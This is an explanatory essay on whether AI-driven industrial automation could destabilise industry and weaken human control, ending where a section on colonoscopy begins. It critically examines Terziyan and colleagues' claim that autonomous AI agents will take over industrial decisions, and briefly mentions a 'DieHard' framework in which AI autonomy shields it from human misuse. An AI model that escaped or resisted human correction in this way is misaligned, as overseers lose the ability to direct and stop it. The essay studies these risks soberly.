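# Whether AI-driven automation could destabilise industry and weaken human control over it

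## Industrial ecosystems and what AI controls in them

AI-driven industrial automation is the use of machine-learning systems to make or prepare decisions that people or simpler software used to make in factories, process plants and the firms around them. These decisions range from how far to open a valve to which supplier gets next month's order. Relays, thermostats and robots repeating a fixed path automated production lines for decades before anyone trained a neural network on factory data. An engineer writes the rule in a conventional controller and can read it back later, but a machine-learning system derives its rule from examples, and often nobody can state that rule in full.

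Firms adopt such systems to cut stoppages, energy use and defects. One worry is that plants and suppliers that rely on the same software might break down together or stop improving. Another is that people might keep their job titles and control rooms but lose the ability to control what the plants do. Evidence for one worry is not necessarily evidence for the other, because a network of plants could run smoothly for years without anyone having a practical way to change what it does, or break down every month with people firmly in charge.

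### One car, from ore to customer

An industrial ecosystem is the set of firms, suppliers, workers, research bodies, infrastructure and regulators that together produce a class of goods. Car making is a convenient example because a single car requires so many trades.

The steel in a car door starts as iron ore, which a ship carries from a mine to a steelworks. The steelworks smelts the ore and rolls the steel into coiled sheet, and a stamping plant presses the sheet into panels. A chip factory sells a processor to a firm that builds window motors. That firm sells the motor to another, which assembles the door interior and delivers it, often only hours before the assembly line needs it. The assembly plant welds and paints the body, fits the doors and sends the car to a dealer. Orders travel the other way. The carmaker plans production from the dealer's forecast of spring demand, the door supplier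 buys motors to meet that plan, and the motor firm buys chips to fill the door supplier's order.

Much of the ecosystem is not directly involved in making the door. The electricity grid and the ports have to work. Software firms maintain the planning systems, universities train the metallurgists, and a public authority has to approve the model before anyone may sell it.

A person or a machine makes a decision at each of these steps. A furnace operator sets a temperature, an inspector passes or rejects a weld, and a buyer at the motor firm decides how many weeks of chips to keep in stock. Firms can use AI for any of these decisions, but some mistakes do far more damage than others. A mistake about a weld may spoil one door, while a mistake about chip stocks can stop an assembly plant on another continent whose managers have never heard of the motor firm.

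### Three levels of human control

Human control here means people's ability to understand, direct, stop and change a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a compatible but more abstract definition, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control always belongs to somebody and is held at a particular level. One group can have control while another has lost it, and people who lose control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. In industry, it helps to consider control of the plant, the firm and the whole industry separately.

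At the plant, human control means that the people on site can tell what the process is doing, change its targets and stop it safely. If operators lost that control, they would see a temperature climb without knowing why, or switch to manual and be unable to hold the process steady.

A carmaker could have excellent operators in every plant and still lose control as a firm. This could happen if its purchasing and scheduling ran through software whose choices no manager could reconstruct, and if replacing that software would halt production for months. The symptom would be that the board decides, for example, to drop a supplier or hold more stock, and the company never does it.

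Loss of control is harder to define for a whole industry, since no one person controls it even now. Governments, courts, unions, investors and customers each have some control. It would be lost if none of them, alone or together, could change what the industry makes, how safely it makes it or who benefits. This could happen even if every plant had a working stop button.

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinate parts whose goals agree well enough with the overall one. This list helps diagnose how control fails. The operator who cannot hold the process steady has a broken loop or too little capacity, the board has a problem with subordinate goals, and a society that cannot redirect an industry may have lost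 the ability to reset the goal. They also argue that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it, which widens the question well beyond scenarios in which a machine takes over.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers usually describe the computers of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s. It arranges them in levels, from the devices that interact directly with the physical process up to the office network. The lower levels make up operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and run physical equipment.

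The oven that hardens the paint on car bodies shows how the levels work together. At level 0, sensors measure the air temperature and valves feed gas to the burners. At level 1, a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, compares the measured temperature with the target many times a minute and adjusts the valves. At level 2, an operator uses screens to watch this one oven, change the target and receive alarms. At level 3, which covers the whole site, a manufacturing execution system sets the order in which car bodies enter the oven, and a database called a historian stores years of readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which handle customer orders, purchasing and accounts.

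The most authoritative public attempt to place AI on this ladder is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it in December 2025 with eight other security agencies from seven countries, including the US. The document covers both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI can be used, but not how common each use is.

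| Purdue level | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensor readings serve as training data and can reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: supervision of one line or process | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
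| 3: supervision of the site | Predictive models estimate when machines will need maintenance; other models recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and AI agents streamline office and engineering work; other tools analyse plant and office data together, for instance to detect intrusions |

The table includes three kinds of AI. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate one thing, such as the chance that a fan bearing will fail within 30 days. A large language model replies to requests written in ordinary language. Its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent acts by itself towards a goal. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that newer agents, which are built on language models, also split an objective into subtasks, call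 other software to carry them out, check the intermediate results and adjust the next step. A predictive model would only flag the bearing, while an agent could also look up the part, compare prices, order one and book the repair.

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may draw on data copied out of the plant network. The split makes sense because a controller must always react on time, and a model that varies its answers or invents facts is a poor fit for that job. The nine agencies say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also expect the boundary to move, because equipment makers are building AI into their devices, and they foresee devices that can engineer and modify control themselves.

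Even if the boundary holds, an AI system's level is a weak guide to its influence. An agent at level 4 doesn't operate valves directly, but when it moves a rush order to the front of the queue, it changes which bodies enter the oven, which parts the warehouse releases and how long a machine runs before its next service. Its decisions reach the plant as ordinary work orders even when network engineers keep its software out.

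### Advice, approved action and closed-loop control

The level does not determine how much a person still decides. With advice, a model alerts the oven operator that the burners are drifting, and the operator decides whether and how to respond. With approved action, the software prepares a change, such as lowering the target temperature by four degrees, and makes it once the operator confirms. In closed-loop control, the system acts on its own measurements without a person approving each action.

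Closed-loop control is ordinary. The level 1 controller in the paint oven has always worked that way, and oil refineries have used computers to adjust many variables at once, based on engineers' mathematical models of the process, since well before the current wave of AI. The new element is a learned model inside the loop. CISA makes a related distinction between passive systems, which make recommendations, and active systems, which influence control directly. It urges caution with active systems because trouble can escalate before an operator notices. It advises limiting active control without a human in the loop, setting thresholds that bring a person in, and making sure that every AI-enabled process can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Manual operation requires staff who still know how to run the process, and CISA warns in the same document that they may lose that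 skill.

The categories are less distinct in practice. An operator who confirms 200 proposals a shift without reading them is approving them only formally. A closed loop, meanwhile, may have very little freedom if engineers let the model move a target by at most two degrees.

Companies have documented a few cases of learned models in closed loops. The best known is the cooling of Google's data centres. From 2016 a machine-learning system recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and staff applied them. In August 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that the system no longer relied on staff to apply the settings. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permissible combination to the local control system, which checked it against the operators' limits before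 acting. The companies reported average energy savings of around 30%. Operators could return the site to conventional control at any time.

In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run part of a distillation process for 35 consecutive days. Such systems learn by trial and error to improve a score. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not control the process well. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, put the system into regular use in 2023 after about a year of trials.

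Both accounts come from companies with a commercial or reputational interest in reporting success, though each describes a real installation and a system that stayed in service after the trial. In both cases, the learned system controlled one well-instrumented process within limits that people had set, with an older control method available as a fallback. Neither system was close to running a factory, but they show that learned closed-loop control of physical plant has been feasible for some years, including in a chemical works where mistakes are expensive.

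Agents that coordinate whole factories are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA (2026) described a "factory manager agent" built on a language model. In its reference example, a camera on a circuit-board line raises an alert, one agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to carry it to a repair station, and a third searches the data for the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. NVIDIA demonstrated the robot-fleet agent with simulation software, and developers must apply for early access to the whole package. The company also describes agents that plan rush orders at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, and says the system can save up to 20% of costs, which is a seller's best-case figure. Each factory's developers define which decisions an operator must review, so the same product could provide advice in one plant and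 closed-loop control in another.

### How far adoption has gone

Official statistics count robots, firms that use AI and workers who use AI. They provide little information about how many decisions AI makes, and people can easily pick the number that suits their argument.

The main source for the United States is a Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million businesses, run every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all firms, and 37% of those with 250 or more employees, used AI in early May 2026. The overall share for the second quarter was just over 21%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by the news site TechInformed.

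Manufacturing lags behind. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculated that the new wording raised the figure for manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, the largest relative increase among the five sectors compared. This implies that towards the end of 2025 about 4.7% of manufacturers used AI in production and about 12.2% used it for any business function. So more than half of the manufacturers that used AI seem to have used it only outside production. The share of manufacturers using AI has probably risen since. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, noted that manufacturers expected an increase of 5 to 6 percentage points within six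 months, and showed that firms' expectations in this survey had tracked later use quite well.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher AI use from a different Census survey, a mandatory questionnaire covering about 28,500 manufacturing plants. In that survey, 22.8% of plants reported some AI use as early as 2021. It counts plants rather than firms, and large firms, which adopt AI more, own many plants. It also asks specifically about industrial technology, while the other is a general business survey that asks about the past two weeks. The paper finds that adoption is far lower when weighted by how intensively plants use the technology. Both surveys' figures are probably accurate, which would mean that a fair minority of plants have had some AI for years but few manufacturers depend on it to make things.

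Workers are ahead of their employers in adopting AI. Another survey in Allen's note implies that roughly 40% of people employed in manufacturing used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. Most of this use is presumably for text and search, but it still matters for control, because an engineer who asks a chatbot about a valve setting brings AI advice into the plant that no inventory of plant systems will list.

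European figures look roughly similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. The most common use was analysing written language. These figures cover the whole economy and leave out the smallest firms, so they are not exactly comparable with the American ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls AI adoption in EU manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented". Pharmaceuticals and electronics lead, while food processing, textiles and basic metals trail, so the chip factory in the car example would be well ahead of the steelworks.

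Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, drew on about 117,000 responses to a special set of Census questions. They found that firms using AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. Two thirds of users said that AI only assisted with tasks. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which breaks down the same data, 10.1% of AI-using businesses nationally had replaced an employee's task with AI. The percentages are rough for manufacturing, because the response rate was only around 10% and the sample includes firms from every sector, but the ordering is still informative. AI is advising the people who set a company's direction well before it has reached most of the machines,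 so human control is likely to come under pressure first at the level of the firm rather than the plant.

The questions do not cover whether a person approves what the AI does, so a firm whose planners glance at a forecast and a firm whose software places orders unattended each count as one user.

Robots are easier to count than uses of AI. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) counts 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations for 2029. Car makers remain the largest buyers in the United States, accounting for 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots, according to preliminary figures in the federation's *US Robot Industry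 Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). These figures don't measure the use of AI, since many industrial robots repeat a programmed path and learn nothing. But software already controls how these robots move heavy objects, and a learned model could one day choose the movements.

Judging by how slowly robots spread, that probably won't happen everywhere at once. Goldschlag points out that the first industrial robot went to work in 1961, and that 60 years later 12% of US manufacturing plants had any robots, though the share was 31% in transport equipment. Software spreads faster than machinery, and an AI feature can arrive in an existing controller through an update, but somebody still has to fit it to old machines, patchy data and a process that cannot stop for experiments. Cunha and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a round table of engineers in November 2025, report that many industrial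 deployments of AI still centre on generating text, images and code.

### What would count as fragility or stagnation

Fragility is the tendency of a small disturbance to cause a disproportionately large loss of output. One can express it as the ratio of the share of output lost to the share of capacity the disturbance directly hit. If a fire closes 1% of a network's capacity, the ratio is 1 if output falls by 1% and 30 if output falls by 30%.

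Car making has long scored badly on this measure, because a car missing one part cannot be sold. A dramatic stoppage in a supply network that uses AI is therefore weak evidence that AI made the network fragile. Better evidence would be that, for disturbances of similar size, the ratio rose after the network adopted AI, and rose more than in comparable networks that did not. It would also be evidence if one software update stopped several plants within the same hour, when previously they had failed one at a time. A year without disruptions is weak evidence either way, since the ratio can be measured only when something breaks. AI could also lower the ratio, for example by finding a substitute supplier in minutes.

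Stagnation is a lasting slowdown in the improvement of products and processes, even if output stays high. Signs would include defects per car that no longer fall, energy use per tonne of steel that stays level, and new models that take as long to bring into production as they did ten years before. Economists' broadest measure of improvement is growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used to produce it. Attributing stagnation to AI would again require evidence that improvement had slowed at plants that adopted it relative to similar plants that had not.

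*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares US manufacturers across Census surveys for 2017 and 2021. A plant one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had total factor productivity 1.33% lower at first, as firms rebuilt their processes around the new tools. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use then went with labour productivity growth about 2% higher over the four years. Economists call this dip before a rise a J-curve. A few bad years after adoption therefore do not establish lasting stagnation, because they may reflect adjustment. However, the rise is an average over the plants that survived, and the data do not show exactly when each plant adopted AI or reached its turning point. The performance data also stop in 2022, before factories had much chance to use language models or the agents built on them.

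## The argument that people will lose their place in industrial decisions

AI still has a small part in most factories' production decisions, so the claim that people will lose their place in those decisions is a forecast. Its most direct version is *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Procedia Computer Science* by Vagan Terziyan of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, Svitlana Gryshko, Olena Kaikova and Mariia Golovianko. Terziyan lists it on his web page of selected results, *Best Papers Video Presentations*, under the heading "Showing how autonomous AI will destroy human industry", which is worded as a statement rather than a question. Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material*, set out the reasoning step by step and defend it against a charge of bias.

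People who make this argument fear an industry that runs very capably, no longer needs human intelligence, and drifts in directions that have nothing to do with human interests. "Destroy" is a slightly misleading word for this, because they do not predict that factories will stop. People could lose control of the whole industry even in a year of record output.

### Five assumptions

The argument rests on five assumptions, which Terziyan and colleagues give in this order:

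1. AI's cognitive performance is growing faster than people's. Otherwise firms would have no general reason to prefer a model's judgement to an engineer's, and would hand over only the tasks that happen to suit machines.
2. People who rely on AI often do so at the expense of their own abilities. If they kept their abilities, a production planner could delegate scheduling for ten years and take it back within a week.
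3. This happens in professional and industrial work as well as in education. If only students lost skills, experienced staff could still judge what the AI proposed and train the newcomers.
4. Highly capable AI has to be autonomous, both to improve itself and to limit misuse by authoritarian regimes. This assumption rules out the obvious remedy, which is to keep AI under tight restrictions.
5. Because people will depend on them, autonomous systems may not steer industry in line with human values. Without this last step people would become unnecessary, but industry would go on serving them.

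The first assumption is the most likely to be true. Terziyan and colleagues cite, among other things, a review in which GPT-4 answered 81% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 58% for its predecessor, and models have improved a lot since. But rapid general improvement does not show that a model is better at making a particular plant's decisions, which may depend on things nobody has recorded.

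The fourth is the oddest, because the forecast doesn't need it. Firms may give AI autonomy because it costs less than paying someone to approve every order, whether or not autonomy is essential. The argument would be stronger if it relied on that motive instead.

Terziyan and colleagues say the scenarios they warn of have a "high likelihood", but this is hard to sustain because their argument depends on five assumptions all being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The 80% is only an illustration, but anyone who calls the conclusion likely has to be considerably surer than that of every assumption. The fifth assumption is only that autonomous systems *may not* follow human values, so the conclusion can't be firmer than "may" either.

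### A dilemma drawn as six curves

Terziyan and colleagues derive a dilemma from these assumptions. If people restrict AI, they stay in charge and have to keep developing their own abilities, but they may be unable to solve industry's increasingly complex problems with only limited AI to help them. If people give AI full autonomy, it develops into a collective superintelligence, a group of AI systems whose joint ability far exceeds that of people, and can solve the problems alone. People delegate all their thinking to it, lose the ability to think for themselves, and are no longer needed.

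A figure with two plots illustrates this, with three curves in each.

| Curve | If people restrict AI | If AI is autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Rise steeply, perhaps beyond what people with limited AI can solve | AI eventually handles all of them without people |
| AI capability | Grows fast, within limits | Grows faster still |
| Human ability | Rises very slowly | Clearly declines |

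The curves are conceptual drawings. Terziyan and colleagues write that they do not claim to have derived the figure from regression or simulation, and describe it as a distillation of dozens of peer-reviewed studies. The evidence for challenges includes a survey of more than 900 experts and an index that counts mentions of uncertainty in economic reports. The evidence for AI includes computing power, exam results and prices, and the evidence for human ability includes doctors' diagnoses and school test marks. These measures have no common scale, so they cannot show that one curve outpaces another.

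The curve for challenges also has little to do with factories. Its sources deal with global risks, economic uncertainty and digital repression rather than problems such as defects or late deliveries. The uncertainty index is weak support for the curve's steady, steep climb because it rises in spikes, around the oil shocks of the 1970s, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020.

A more serious problem is that much of the evidence fits a different curve from the one it is meant to support. To show how AI grows while people control it, Terziyan and colleagues cite, for example, the computing power used to train leading models, which increased four- to fivefold a year. They conclude that AI is keeping pace with global challenges and already outpacing them in many domains. But if AI can do that under human control, the restricted half of the dilemma no longer holds. They could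 answer that today's AI is not restricted in the sense they mean and that future limits would slow it down, but then the growth data would describe neither half of the figure.

The evidence for faster growth under autonomy has a similar weakness. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and beat an earlier version, trained on human games, by 100 games to 0. Another system controlled 19 magnetic coils to hold the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, and a third cut the energy use of commercial cooling systems by 9% to 13%. These systems were "autonomous" in the sense that they learned without human examples or acted without waiting for approval. People still chose the task and defined success, as they did for the cooling of Google's data centres. The cases show that a narrow closed loop can perform very well under human direction, which is close to the opposite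 of what the dilemma requires.

The supplement's table lists seven studies as evidence for the decline in human ability: three of clinicians, three laboratory experiments and one trial in schools, none of them in a factory. In all seven, people used AI tools that people controlled, which is the situation in the left-hand plot, where human ability *rises*. Terziyan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that ability would decline faster under autonomous AI, since human-controlled AI at least requires some skill in writing instructions. That may be right, but none of the seven studies measured it.

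The evidence from industry is mostly about how well AI performs. One cited system laid out computer chips in under six hours and matched or beat human experts. This is relevant to what AI can do in engineering, but it doesn't show whether the engineers who used the system got worse at designing chips. The third assumption therefore has reasonable support for some professions but hardly any for industrial work.

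There are also many options between the two halves of the dilemma, and the figure's own caption calls for a balanced approach. Firms can choose between restriction and autonomy separately for each decision. The Japanese chemical plant that let a learning system run part of its distillation process did not also let it choose the plant's products or suppliers. The dilemma would become real if many small grants of autonomy, each sensible by itself, added up to a situation that people could no longer reverse. The six curves do not show whether firms would behave this way over time.

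### AI as a user of AI

The curves do not show how people would drop out of decisions in practice. Terziyan and colleagues suggest that once AI surpasses people in analysis and planning, the last valuable human skill may be prompting, which means writing the right questions and instructions for a language model. They argue that machines are taking over this skill too. Language models can already search for better wordings of their own instructions, learn when to use a calculator or a search engine, and review a failed attempt before trying again. A system that combines these abilities can use AI much as a person would, by breaking a goal into parts, assigning the parts to other models and judging the results.

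The idea began as a hopeful proposal in *AI as a user of AI* (Shukla, Terziyan and Tiihonen, 2024), which describes a conversation among three AI systems. A human expert states a problem. A "prompt generator" turns it into a question, a "prompt responder" answers, and the generator uses the answer to ask a better question. This continues until they reach a conclusion or a set number of rounds. The third AI, a "compliance officer", rewrites the questions and answers passing between them to fit legal and ethical rules. Shukla and colleagues expected this to produce good and responsible solutions.

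Shukla and colleagues tried the idea only on a small scale, with ChatGPT 3.5. In one trial they passed messages by hand between two copies of the model, one playing a young researcher and the other an expert. The two discussed whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly, a famous question in computer science. Shukla and colleagues judged that after several rounds the exchange had at least made the problem understandable. The trial shows that two models can hold a useful conversation, but it gives little evidence about whether they could run a supply chain.

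The later work presents the same arrangement as a warning. Terziyan and colleagues write that AI agents could start, define and conclude planning, scheduling, quality control and negotiations with suppliers, and could bargain with other models. In the car example, an agent at the door supplier would detect a shortage of window motors, request offers from several motor firms' agents, negotiate the price and delivery date, and place the order. The supplier's human buyer might learn of the deal only afterwards, from the accounts. Other AI would become the main customer of industrial AI, and people would be left to grant licences and review safety, often after the agents had finished most of the work.

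This differs from ordinary automation because a person no longer begins the decision. Reordering software has long placed orders when stock fell below a level that a buyer had chosen. An agent takes over much more of the buyer's job when it also decides what level to aim for, which suppliers to ask and when an offer is good enough.

But an agent that writes its own instructions does not necessarily choose its own aims. It may prompt itself a thousand times while keeping to a maximum price and a minimum stock level that the company's managers set. As long as the managers understand those criteria and can change them, they can still reset the agent's goals, which is Chin and colleagues' first requirement for control. They lose that ability if the criteria come from other agents and nobody can reconstruct them. Whether self-prompting agents come to set the agenda depends on what each firm allows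 them to decide, although Terziyan and colleagues treat that step as almost automatic.

Reviewing and licensing are also significant powers. The authority that approves new car models can keep one off the road without designing any cars itself. The danger is that reviewers lack the time or knowledge to refuse anything, like the oven operator who approves proposals without reading them.

Terziyan and colleagues concede that autonomous agents still fail in systematic ways, and cite a 2023 evaluation of early agents. Those failures offer little reassurance now that NVIDIA describes factory agents that pass work to one another. But most of the American businesses that used AI in the Census data still used AI only as an assistant. The technical part of the forecast has therefore held up well, while its claim that people are already becoming obsolete in industrial decisions goes far beyond what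 most firms report.

### Why autonomous AI counts as the lesser risk

Terziyan and colleagues warn that autonomous AI could leave people without control, but they conclude that AI under "flawed, short-sighted, and biased" human control is the greater risk. They compare human overseers to central planners, who could never gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy, and they fear what authoritarian governments would do with obedient machines.

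The warning and the conclusion can both be true, since both outcomes may be bad and one of them worse. But in the conclusion, autonomous AI is the lesser risk only if it has well-aligned incentives and several layers of governance. People would have to build and maintain those safeguards, and according to the rest of the argument, they will be losing the ability to do so. The comparison is also uneven, because it is between well-governed autonomous AI and badly run human control. The ranking could easily reverse if competent human control were compared with autonomous AI that nobody has aligned.

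Their evidence of misuse is sound but limited. One study they cite found that Chinese police bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases dampened later protest. This shows what a government can do with AI it controls, but not whether an autonomous system would refuse a dictator and still obey a safety inspector. Terziyan lists a companion paper on "DieHard", a framework in which autonomy protects AI from human misuse. In a plant, such a system would need to distinguish a saboteur from an operator who presses stop for a good reason, and mistaking either for the other could be dangerous.

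### The replies to the charge of bias

At least one reviewer asked for statistics to back the thesis. Terziyan and colleagues reply that they meant the paper to provoke and to serve as a wake-up call about risks that numbers may not yet capture. They add that they drew on about 150 academic sources, many of them statistical studies, so repeating the analyses would be redundant. This is a fair defence of writing a conceptual paper, but it does not address the main gap, which is that none of the studies tested whether the separate effects they measured combine into one trend.

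They describe the evidence inconsistently. They call it "not conclusive" and write that it does not prove inevitable cognitive decline, but elsewhere they say that it confirms their concerns and is "overwhelming". The cautious description fits the studies much better. They also count findings that merely fail to contradict an assumption as indirect support for it, which is a generous standard when so few of the studies involve industry.

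Terziyan and colleagues then reverse each of their assumptions and argue that the opposing views lack an empirical foundation. A critic doesn't have to defend all five reversals, though, since refuting one necessary link is enough. They list five opposing sources and answer them in turn:

- A framework by Zhang and Fenton treats AI as one more tool that extends human thought. They answer that it is a concept and not a test.
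- Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that using AI had improved his own thinking. They dismiss this as an anecdote, reasonably enough.
- A review of AI in mental health care describes AI and clinicians as complementing each other. They point out that it did not follow what happened to the clinicians' skills over time.
- A review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI often do worse than one of the partners working alone. They claim this as support, because it shows that collaboration needs deliberate design. It does show that, but poor teamwork today is not evidence that anyone has lost a skill.
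- A study of language professionals found better working memory after training in AI-assisted live subtitling. They call the result promising but too specialised to apply to other professions.

The last answer is correct, but it applies equally to their own evidence for decline, some of which comes from endoscopists and Turkish schoolchildren, who cannot stand for the whole workforce any more than subtitlers can. The school trial also found no significant loss among pupils whose AI tutor gave structured guidance, so a tool's design may matter as much as how often people use it. Terziyan and colleagues accept that only long-term observation can confirm or refute their chain of assumptions. For industry, that would mean testing the same operators and engineers without AI before their plant adopts it and again years later, alongside similar staff at plants that have not adopted it.

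## How operators can lose the skill to take over

Most of Terziyan and colleagues' evidence about lost skill comes from clinics, laboratories and schools, but people worried about it in process plants long before modern AI. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. She reported no new experiment, but reasoned from earlier studies about what happens to a job once a machine does most of it.

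### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often see the operator as the unreliable part of a plant, so they automate every task they can. The operator keeps the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate, which are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new temperature, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, and the temperature swings around the target. Without practice, operators lose the finer parts of the skill, such as knowing when and how far to turn a valve. A veteran who has spent years watching a screen may therefore handle the process like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction.

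To take over, operators also need a general understanding of how the process behaves, which they build through use and forget when they stop using it. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who responds to an alarm on a process that has run automatically all week doesn't get that time to prepare.

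Automation takes away operators' practice, yet they need more than ordinary skill when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong by then.

Operators also have to monitor the automatic system, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is working properly. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and weighs them faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

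Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. She treats this as evidence of how much people value their skill. Running the process manually probably also left those operators better prepared than most in the industry for a breakdown.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

Bainbridge warned that good automatic control can hide a developing fault until it is too late for an operator to take over and correct it. For example, if a burner in a paint oven slowly clogs, the controller opens the gas valve a little wider each day to keep the temperature on target. The temperature reading looks normal until the valve can open no further.

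An operator can fail to notice a problem, fail to understand it, or fail to act on it correctly. One operator never looks at the valve position and misses the problem. Another sees the temperature fall but wrongly blames the sensor. A third diagnoses the burner correctly, but switches to manual and sends the temperature swinging. The remedies differ, since a better alarm would help only the first operator.

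Machine learning probably makes automation harder to understand, because staff often cannot look up a rule that explains why a model opened a valve. CISA says that a model can become less accurate as the process moves away from the data it was trained on, and that plant staff may misread its output or lack the expertise to troubleshoot it.

AI also extends the problem to other jobs. Bainbridge counted scheduling and diagnosis among the skills that need practice. A planner who has let an AI agent schedule production for five years is in much the same position as an operator who has stopped turning valves.

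### Failing to notice

According to vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarms failed.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed without any warning to the operators. For more than an hour they believed that their grid was fine, while power lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off one after another. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional, and the operators hadn't necessarily lost any skill, but they had come to depend on an alarm system that looked the same when it had failed as when the grid was healthy.

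People can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who each read 50 breast X-rays alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on about 20% of the images, and even the most experienced on only about 46%.

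This happened within a single experiment, so it cannot be the result of skills fading over years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to a medical journal, also distinguishes automation bias, an immediate lapse of judgement, from the slower loss of skill that comes from practising a task less. In a plant, automation bias would matter on the first day of adoption, while deskilling might take years to appear. The two can reinforce each other, because someone who has lost the skill to judge a machine's advice has little choice but to accept it.

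### What happened to airline pilots

Pilots are the closest well-studied relatives of control-room operators. They supervise automation for hours and must occasionally take over within seconds.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul airline fleets to fly a landing approach by hand, using only raw instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who get few landings a month and use automation for most of each flight, kept less precisely to the correct path. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did, which fits Bainbridge's claim that a veteran can become a beginner again. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of automation from that of flying few approaches, but operators of a highly automated plant also have few chances to practise manual control.

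*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, reported a different result in 2014. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied the level of automation. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. They did worse at mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With everything switched off, crews had to work out the position in their heads and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science, a science news service, as "flat-out intellectual work".

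The two studies may disagree less about hand skills than they seem to. Pilots can lose some precision and still fly well enough, and 16 pilots are too few to reveal a modest loss. Casner and colleagues' result is more worrying for industry, because it is easier to give operators simple manual controls than an understanding of what the process is doing. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots keep their mental skills better if they actively follow what the automation does, so the loss may depend on how people supervise as well as for how long.

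### The colonoscopy dispute

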